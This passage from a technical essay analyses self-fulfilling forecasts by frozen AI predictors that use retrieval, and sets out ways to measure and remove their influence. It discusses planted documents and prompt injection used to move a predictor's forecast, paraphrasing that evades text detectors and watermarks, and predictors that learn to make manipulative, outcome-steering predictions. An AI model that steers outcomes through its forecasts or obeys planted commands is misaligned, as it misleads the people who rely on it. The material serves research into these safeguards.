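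The range may also be too wide to help. In the rescue example, the bank is certain to fail if nobody publishes a forecast, so the range must include 1. Announcing a failure probability of 1 brings a rescue, so the range must also include 0. It therefore covers every probability from 0 to 1, which is accurate but gives depositors no information about whether the bank will fail.

The conditions for the simple result can also fail. Depositors might find "between 5% and 50%" more alarming than either figure alone. In Heitzig's detailed version of the startup example, uncertainty unsettles the founder. If the set need not be an interval, the smallest one there consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. He also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. Designers would have to choose between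 the two versions in advance, so some discretion remains, but with them rather than the oracle.

The oracle needs to estimate how people would react to every range it might announce, but outcomes provide evidence only about the one it does announce. Heitzig lists this practical difficulty among the open questions. A frozen predictor might retrieve a few past reactions to forecasts, but most of these would be reactions to single numbers rather than ranges.

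### Asking about a world without the forecast

Another way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts is to ask a counterfactual query, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody read the answer. The correct answer is 0.05, but once people read it, the actual risk is 0.095, nearly twice the figure they were given. This illustrates Heitzig's objection that such answers describe a situation the reader isn't in.

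The inaccuracy may be worth accepting. If the predictor gives the counterfactual answer every month, the forecast stays at 0.05 and the risk at 0.095. A consistent forecast is accurate but raises the risk to 0.5. For the bank's depositors, the less accurate policy is clearly better, provided they understand what the number means.

This works only as long as the predictor can estimate what the risk would be if nobody read its forecast, and fresh documents make that harder. After a year of ordinary forecasts, the news may include reports that depositors read them and withdrew their money. A query with the premise that nobody has ever read a forecast would then contradict the documents in the same context.

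The probability of *y* given a context *x* is the probability of *x* and *y* together divided by the probability of *x*. If the context contradicts itself, both probabilities are zero and the result is undefined. Bengio and colleagues therefore guarantee a unique answer only when the context is possible given the training data. Without that guarantee, an error or a hidden preference could determine the answer, because the evidence doesn't.

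The contradiction is rarely complete, since newspapers can be wrong, but a context that is merely very unlikely can also produce a bad answer. Suppose the news reports heavy withdrawals, and there is a 98% chance that the forecast caused them and a 2% chance that depositors learned of hidden losses. The bank has an 80% chance of failing if there are hidden losses, and a 5% chance if there are neither hidden losses nor a forecast.

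If the predictor treats "nobody read the forecast" as an ordinary fact, it has to rule out the first explanation. It then counts the forecast's influence as evidence against the bank, concludes that the bank has hidden losses, and answers 0.80. But the person asking wanted to know what would have happened without the forecast. For that question, the chance of hidden losses should stay at 2%, and the answer is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.80, or about 0.065.

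### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to limit the premise to the next answer. The query is then what will happen if the system publishes nothing this time, given that people read the earlier forecasts. No document about the past contradicts that premise. The Scientist AI design already includes such a query, because the guardrail has to estimate the risk of harm if the system gives no prediction.

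Its weakness is that earlier forecasts may still be having an effect. Suppose half of a forecast's influence arrives a month late:

risk = 0.05 + 0.45 × this month's forecast + 0.45 × last month's forecast

A predictor that always leaves out the effect of its current answer will then publish 0.05 plus 0.45 times its last forecast. Its forecasts settle at about 0.09 and the actual risk at about 0.13. That risk is higher than the 0.095 that results from leaving out the effects of all its forecasts, but far lower than 0.5.

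Extending the intervention to past forecasts, by asking for the risk given do(publish nothing last month), would not solve this. The articles about the withdrawals are still in the context, and they would be very unlikely if nobody had published a forecast. The predictor would again attribute the withdrawals to another cause and might infer hidden losses.

Causal inference has a standard three-step method for such questions. The predictor first uses the articles to infer the facts that the forecast didn't cause, such as the state of the bank's loans. It then removes the forecast from its model of events. Finally, it works out what would have happened given those same facts and no forecast. The articles are evidence about the real world, so the predictor doesn't have to explain how they could have appeared in the imagined one. The causal models in the Scientist AI design have the parts this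 calculation needs, but Bengio and colleagues require only that the Predictor answer questions about interventions.

In the original bank example, this method amounts to subtracting the effect of last month's forecast from last month's risk. Even a rough estimate of the effect removes most of the drift:

| Predictor's estimate of its influence (true value 0.9) | Forecast settles at | Actual risk |
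|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

The result is encouraging, because no predictor will know its influence exactly. But it depends on the predictor having a record of what it published, and on people's reactions staying roughly the same. An operator could improve the estimate of this influence by occasionally withholding forecasts at random, as Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle does with its erasures, and comparing what happens with and without publication. The operator would then add the comparison to the predictor's context as evidence, so the weights could stay frozen.

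### Other predictors in the imagined world

A premise about one predictor's answers does not remove the answers of other predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the worry that a counterfactual world without one predictor may still contain others, whose forecasts can also be self-fulfilling.

Suppose that depositors trust two predictors equally, and the bank's risk is 0.05 plus 0.45 times each forecast. Each predictor forecasts what the risk would be if nobody read its own forecast, so each forecast depends on the other. The designers used a counterfactual query to avoid looking for a number consistent with its own effects, but they now have to find two numbers consistent with each other. Both predictors answer 0.09 and the actual risk is 0.13, the same as when half of a single predictor's influence arrived late.

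The problem grows with the number of predictors. If they share the same total influence equally, ten would each predict 0.26 and a hundred would each predict 0.46. Each correctly excludes its own small contribution, but together they raise the bank's risk almost to the 50% that the query was meant to avoid.

The query could instead assume that nobody reads any predictor's forecasts. That would bring the answer back to 0.05, but it would also contradict more of the retrieved news. If many people consult such systems, recent articles will report many events that forecasts influenced. The predictor would have to estimate and remove those effects, even though it has much less information about the readers and influence of other predictors' forecasts than about those of its own.

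## Keeping retrieved evidence independent of the predictor

None of these corrections would be needed if the documents in the predictor's context were not influenced by anyone's forecasts. An operator can reduce that influence by restricting the sources, screening the search results, or occasionally withholding a forecast to learn what happens without it. Most of these measures stop only one kind of contamination, and several leave the predictor with older or less complete information.

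### Restricting the sources

Among types of evidence, instrument readings are the hardest for a forecast to contaminate. A rain gauge's reading, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone has published about the weather. Official registers, such as court records and filed company accounts, are the next hardest to contaminate, followed by curated collections, whose editors admit documents under a written rule.

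These sources keep out most copied text. If a predictor publishes a 60% chance that a regulator will approve a merger, and five newspapers repeat the figure, none of the articles will appear in the regulator's register. But a register can still include events that the forecast caused. If depositors withdraw their money after reading the predictor's forecast that a bank may fail, the bank's next report to its supervisor will correctly show lower deposits. The predictor still has to estimate how much of the fall its forecast caused.

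The drawback is that this evidence arrives late. For the office that changes hands at a rate of 20% a year, a calibrated predictor 18 months past its cutoff has an expected squared error of 0.20 on whether the old holder remains. A register that runs three months behind reduces this to about 0.05, which is almost as good as the earlier web search that found 90% of changes. The same delay would make a register useless for a bank run, which can be over in days.

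Delay also slows harmful loops, which gives people longer to notice them. In the example of a bank whose risk rises by 0.9 points for each point in the published forecast, a predictor that repeats the latest reported risk every month raises its forecast from 5% to 36% in eleven months. If its only source reports quarterly, the same rise takes almost three years. Either way, the forecast ends up near 50%.

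Registers also contain human judgement. A bank supervisor might consult the predictor before rating a bank, and the rating would then enter the register as official evidence, with no sign that the supervisor had consulted the predictor. And registers leave out a lot. A curated collection worked well for German statutes, but the best evidence about a merger may be a reporter's interview with an official.

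### Screening out machine-written text

An operator who wants current pages from the open web could instead filter out model-written ones. Detectors have become very accurate on clean test material. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models. Neither detector made a mistake, though with samples of this size that result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%.

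*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the best closed general-purpose models matched specialised detectors and almost never flagged human writing as AI-generated, in a test with 9,687 human documents. One of these models, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for the specialised detector Pangram.

Ordinary web pages are harder to classify than benchmark text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but they flagged more than that on real web pages used as a control. The error rate measured on the control pages is somewhat too high, because it counts any machine-written text flagged there as a mistake.

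Human text that a program has reworded is harder for detectors to classify. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), detectors set to the same 1% rate flagged between 0% and 20% of paraphrased human documents. Invisible characters, which can get into a web page by accident, made one detector flag 98% of human documents.

An operator who filters out machine-written articles can ignore a detector's "mixed" label and let through those that a person lightly edited, or act on it and lose more human reporting. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI". When the "mixed" label also counted as AI use, false alarms became much more common with Pangram but only slightly more common with GPTZero. When the confidence threshold was loosened as well, GPTZero's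 false alarm rate rose about tenfold.

Even if a detector misses few machine-written pages, the ones it misses can shift a forecast. Suppose it misses 5% of them, independently, and five such pages repeat the merger forecast. At least one gets through 23% of the time. If the predictor treats that page as an independent report that is twice as likely to appear if the merger will be approved as if it won't, its probability of approval rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Druck and Smith make the same point about their own simulations, in which a single self-authored page was often enough to make a model's answers converge.

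A filter for machine authorship also discards useful evidence when it correctly identifies a page as machine-written. Most of the machine-written pages that chatbots cite probably have nothing to do with any particular predictor's forecasts. For example, the filter would discard a machine-written summary of a court ruling published minutes after the ruling, even though it may be the freshest evidence available.

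The same filter lets through an article in which the analyst restates the forecast in her own words, because a person wrote it. Druck and Smith connect this to "knowledge collapse", a term from earlier work for a narrowing of what people collectively know. They note that writers also converged when they all relied on Google's top results, but that AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

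They also suggest removing near-duplicates from the search results, which would reduce the five merger articles to one or two. But this helps only if different, relevant pages exist, and agreement between pages sometimes reflects a real consensus that the predictor should take into account.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that an operator builds into a model's word choices so that a program can find it later. Its advantage over a general detector is that an operator could look for its own watermark and leave other machine-written pages alone.

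Watermarks can remain detectable after random edits. *ByteMark* (2026) tested Google's SynthID watermark by randomly deleting 15% of the words from watermarked texts, or by inserting random tokens amounting to 15% of the length. After either change, the detector still scored a watermarked text above a human-written one more than 99% of the time. The researchers caution that this doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on unedited text.

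Studies disagree on how often paraphrasing removes watermarks. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed SynthID's watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most effective paraphrasing tool succeeded in only 14% of cases. The tests used different tools, and the SynthID test apparently counted a watermark as lost when the detector's verdict fell to "uncertain", which may explain part of the gap. In the SynthID test, the detector gave a confident verdict on only a fifth of watermarked texts before any paraphrasing, and it wrongly found a watermark in 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts.

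A more basic difficulty is that a predictor outputs a number, such as 0.6, which can't contain a pattern of word choices. The operator could publish a distinctive figure such as 0.6137, but most reporters would round it to 60%.

### Matching documents against a log of past forecasts

The operator knows exactly what the predictor has published. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed using such knowledge to detect machine-written text. A company would store everything its model generates and search those texts for matches to a suspicious one. With a database of 15 million generated texts, this method caught paraphrases better than the other detectors tested, because a paraphrase usually keeps the original meaning.

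*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) reports that the method works well after one round of paraphrasing, but that after five rounds its accuracy can fall to about 50%, no better than guessing. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, adds that only a model's owner can keep such a log and that storing users' conversations raises privacy concerns.

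A log of forecasts contains much less to match against later articles. An entry might state only that on 1 March the predictor gave the merger a 60% chance. Suppose the operator discards every later article that gives this merger 60%. If a fifth of the independent articles that give a figure also arrive at 60%, the rule discards them too. It misses articles whose writers turned the predictor's 60% into "likely". It also misses a second forecaster who read the predictor's output and published 62%, because that number is only in the second forecaster's log. Companies could pool their logs, but this would make the privacy problem worse.

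The log of the predictor's dated forecasts is probably more useful as evidence than as a filter. If the predictor receives the log along with the articles, it can consider whether its forecast of 1 March explains the articles of 2 to 6 March. To subtract its influence on a bank's deposits, it also needs to know what it published. The operator should leave out the forecasts' scores, because some models imitate whatever scored well in their context.

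### Changing forecasts at random

Subtracting the predictor's influence requires estimating its size. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014) proposed a way to do this in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. Their example is a search engine with a classifier that predicts whether a page is news. The classifier has learned from old data that news pages get many clicks. Once the search engine starts promoting pages classified as news, they get more clicks, which makes them look even more like news to the classifier.

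They define feedback as a difference between two predictions for the same case:

feedback = next prediction after publishing − next prediction if nothing had been published

Nobody can observe both. Switching off the predictor now and then would help, but Wager and colleagues note that large software systems may not work properly without it. They instead add a small random number to each published prediction. This noise has no connection with anything else in the world, so if the next prediction moves with it, the published prediction must have caused the movement. When the effect is proportional,

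estimated feedback = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

where Cov measures how far two quantities vary together and Var measures the spread of one.

In the bank example, the operator would add or subtract one percentage point at random. The next forecast would be 0.9 points higher or lower on average, which reveals the sensitivity of 0.9. The number of cases needed depends on how much forecasts fluctuate for other reasons:

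standard error ≈ (spread of next prediction / spread of noise) / √n

If forecasts normally vary by 5 points and the added noise is 1 point, an estimate accurate to about 0.1 requires 2,500 cases. With 2 points of noise, it requires 625. Wager and colleagues reduce the number further by first subtracting the part of the next prediction that can be expected from today's. The noise makes the published forecasts only slightly less accurate, since one point adds just 0.0001 to the expected squared error.

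Their method suits a frozen predictor with retrieval unusually well, because they assume that the model's weights are fixed and so measure feedback that arrives through its inputs. The method also works when nobody knows how a forecast gets back into those inputs. It could return through a copied article, a falling deposit figure or an analyst's unattributed opinion, and the estimate would include the feedback from all three.

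The pilot study gives only limited support. Wager and colleagues took a classifier from a working search engine, but they simulated the feedback by altering historical data according to about half a dozen rules. They recovered the general shape of the feedback from about 100,000 cases, and a predictor of mergers or elections has far fewer. Small changes also can't show what would happen if a bank's published risk jumped from 5% to 50%.

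Withholding forecasts at random, like the erasures in Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, makes a larger change. Suppose an operator withholds 10% of its forecasts about similar banks, and the banks fail 9.5% of the time when a 5% forecast is published and 5% of the time when it is withheld. The operator would need about 1,100 banks for this difference to be twice its standard error. If the failure rate's sensitivity to the published forecast were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the failure rates would be 5.5% and 5%, and the operator would need about 85,000 banks.

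Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study this problem more generally. Their test compares the outcomes of groups that received different predictions, and they calculate how many cases it needs under various assumptions. They also identify "regions of indistinguishability", where there are too few cases to detect an effect, so a negative result there doesn't mean that the forecasts are harmless.

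### When other forecasts still circulate

Other predictors' forecasts can remain public even when a predictor's own forecast is withheld. A commenter on Dai's post about counterfactual oracles objected that several groups might build such oracles independently. Each oracle would learn from episodes in which its own answer was erased but the others' answers were still public. The oracles could then learn from one another and eventually make manipulative predictions. Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example, and the commenter suggested several groups each building an oracle for the stock market.

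A frozen predictor wouldn't learn manipulation this way, but its measurements would be less accurate. In the example of two equally trusted predictors, each adds 0.45 points of risk for every point it forecasts. Withholding one predictor's forecast reveals only that predictor's 0.45-point effect, and the bank's risk in the withheld cases still includes the other predictor's influence.

The commenter suggested, as a possible solution, that the predictors use the same random numbers. If two predictors independently withhold 10% of their forecasts, both withhold them in only 1% of cases, and ten predictors all do so in one case in ten billion. If they share random numbers, all of them withhold their forecasts in 10% of cases. This would require competing companies to agree on when to withhold forecasts, and depositors might still remember older forecasts.

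### Telling performative drift from ordinary change

An operator might try to detect feedback without experiments by watching for changes in the data, which statisticians call concept drift. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) distinguish drift caused by a model's own predictions, which they call performative, from drift with other causes.

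In one study, a standard detector that monitors for rising error missed performative drift in every test, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model more accurate. Another standard detector, which monitors for changes in the incoming cases, often detected the drift but couldn't identify its cause.

Their own method, CheckerBoard, replaces the model's predictions for some cases with a fixed pattern. For example, a lender could divide applicants into bands by income, approve everyone in alternate bands regardless of merit, and switch to approving the other bands after 1,000 applications. If approval attracts similar applicants, applications should rise in whichever bands the lender is approving. A statistical test then checks whether the rise is larger than chance would explain.

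CheckerBoard raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of simulated runs without feedback. It worked well on two real datasets with artificial feedback added, but failed on a third, about credit cards, in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Bank failures are similarly rare. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known performative drift, and they acknowledge that deliberately misclassifying people may be unethical.

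Drift detection also has to happen early, because once a model and its environment have settled, the data stop changing, leaving no drift to detect. The bank whose published risk has settled at 50% would look stable. Adding noise would still work there, because a one-point change in the forecast would move the next forecast by 0.9 points.

The operator must be careful how they use the estimated influence. Giving it to the predictor as evidence leaves the weights unchanged, but using it to choose between versions of the predictor would be selection by consequences, even if the aim was to keep the least influential version.

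### Planted documents

The safeguards so far address unintended contamination, but anyone who can put a document in front of a frozen predictor can deliberately influence its forecast. A trader who has bet against a company might plant reports of hidden losses. If the predictor lowers its forecast and investors trust the new forecast, the share price falls and the trader profits. Consequence-invariant training doesn't protect against this, because the trader, not the predictor, is trying to move the price.

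A planted document can contain a command (prompt injection) or a false claim. Bengio and colleagues leave prompt injection outside their safety guarantee, though they expect communication-act records to give some protection. For a planted claim, the predictor would weigh the possibility that it is true against other explanations of why the source made it. They concede that this weighing doesn't rule out attacks on the program that sorts documents into facts and claims.

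Developers of current systems that search the web commonly combine several partial defences. They mark retrieved text as data rather than instructions, train models to ignore commands in it, scan it with a second program, and limit what a model can do without human approval. These measures mainly address commands. A well-written false report contains no commands, so the predictor still has to assess whether it is accurate.

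Suspecting that some reports are planted also makes true reports less useful. Suppose a genuine report that a merger will be approved appears 50% of the time if approval is coming and 5% of the time if it isn't. Reading the report should raise a forecast from 0.6 to 0.94. If there is also a 20% chance that somebody would plant such a report either way, the forecast should rise only to 0.79. A frozen predictor has to estimate that 20% from data that predate its release, when nobody had a reason to deceive it.

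Freezing a predictor also makes repeated attacks easier. An attacker who can query it with their own documents can test many false reports in private until one has the desired effect, and that report may keep working for as long as the model is in use. The operator can block the source but can't correct the weakness in the weights until the next version. Curated collections give attackers fewer ways to insert false reports, but a bribed or deceived editor then has more influence over the forecast.

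### Retraining on a schedule

The main alternative to retrieval is to regularly replace the predictor with one trained on an enlarged dataset. Bengio and colleagues allow that dataset to include the observed effects of earlier predictions.

Retraining gives older information than retrieval does. If a new version is released every year, with training data that end four months before release, the version in use is always between 4 and 16 months out of date. For the office that changes hands at a rate of 20% a year, the expected squared error of a calibrated answer would rise from 0.07 to 0.19 between one release and the next.

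The fixed dataset prevents feedback within one training run, but one version's forecasts can influence the data that later versions learn from. If the second version learns bank risks from outcomes that the first one influenced, and doesn't separate out that influence, it will forecast a higher risk, just as a predictor with retrieval would. With yearly versions, the climb from 5% to 36% would take eleven years instead of eleven months. The new dataset therefore needs a record of what the earlier versions published.

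Selection can also return, depending on how developers decide when to replace a model. A commenter under Dai's post described a learning procedure that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and randomises its parameters when it fails. Over a long enough time, this should produce a model whose actions lead to success in every future episode, even though each decision to keep or randomise the parameters depends only on the latest episode.

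A company that replaces its predictor only after a bad year would follow a similar procedure. Suppose 1% of newly trained predictors steer outcomes. An honest predictor has a good year half the time, so it lasts two years on average, while a steering predictor has a good year 90% of the time and lasts ten. A steering predictor would then be in service about 5% of the time, compared with 1% if the company replaced every predictor on a fixed schedule. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of selection.

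### Model collapse

Retraining on a web full of machine-written text also risks what Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse. They showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that training language models on their own output can make their text less varied, until it no longer resembles the original data. Druck and Smith attribute the collapse to two unavoidable errors, one from training on a limited sample of the source and the other from fitting the model to that sample.

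They illustrate the first cause with a fair die that doesn't show a 2 in ten rolls. If somebody reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again. A forecaster adjusted the same way would give a rare event zero probability because the latest dataset contained no example of it.

Keeping the old data makes a large difference. Two rolls of a fair die differ 83% of the time. If somebody reweights the die after every ten rolls to match only those ten, the chance that two rolls differ falls by a tenth each time on average, to about 10% after 20 rounds. If they reweight it to match every roll so far, including the first ten from the fair die, the average chance never falls below 70%. The Scientist AI plan resembles the second procedure because each new dataset contains the old one.

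This protects less well against the second cause. If every version underestimates rare events, and its output enters the next dataset as if it were ordinary evidence, the errors add up, and faster if machine-written text makes up a growing share of the data. Labelling each forecast as a claim by a particular model should help, but nobody appears to have tested this on a predictor trained the way Bengio and colleagues propose.

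Druck and Smith later found that retrieval caused a similar collapse without any retraining. They suggest it could be more dramatic than the original kind, because an answer depends on a handful of retrieved pages instead of a training set drawn from much of the internet. It is also easier to reverse, because an operator can remove the pages from the collection.

### Comparing the options

Operators can combine these approaches, for instance by retraining every year and using curated retrieval in between. The table lists them separately, and its entries are based on the assumption that many people read and trust the forecasts.

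| Option | Freshness | Training feedback | Context feedback | Performative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | Gets worse every day after the cutoff | None | None, unless users supply recent documents | Present for as long as people trust the forecasts |
| Open-web retrieval | Hours or days behind | None, if nobody tunes the search, the instructions or the choice of model on live results | Copies, paraphrases, other models' forecasts and events that forecasts caused | Present, and can build up as quickly as news appears |
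| Curated retrieval | Days to months behind, depending on the source | None, under the same condition | Few copies, but events that forecasts caused remain | Present, and builds up only as fast as the sources report |
| Scheduled retraining | 4 to 16 months behind in the yearly example | None within a run, but it returns if live results decide which version stays | None during use, but old forecasts and their effects enter the next dataset | Present, and can build up from one version to the next |
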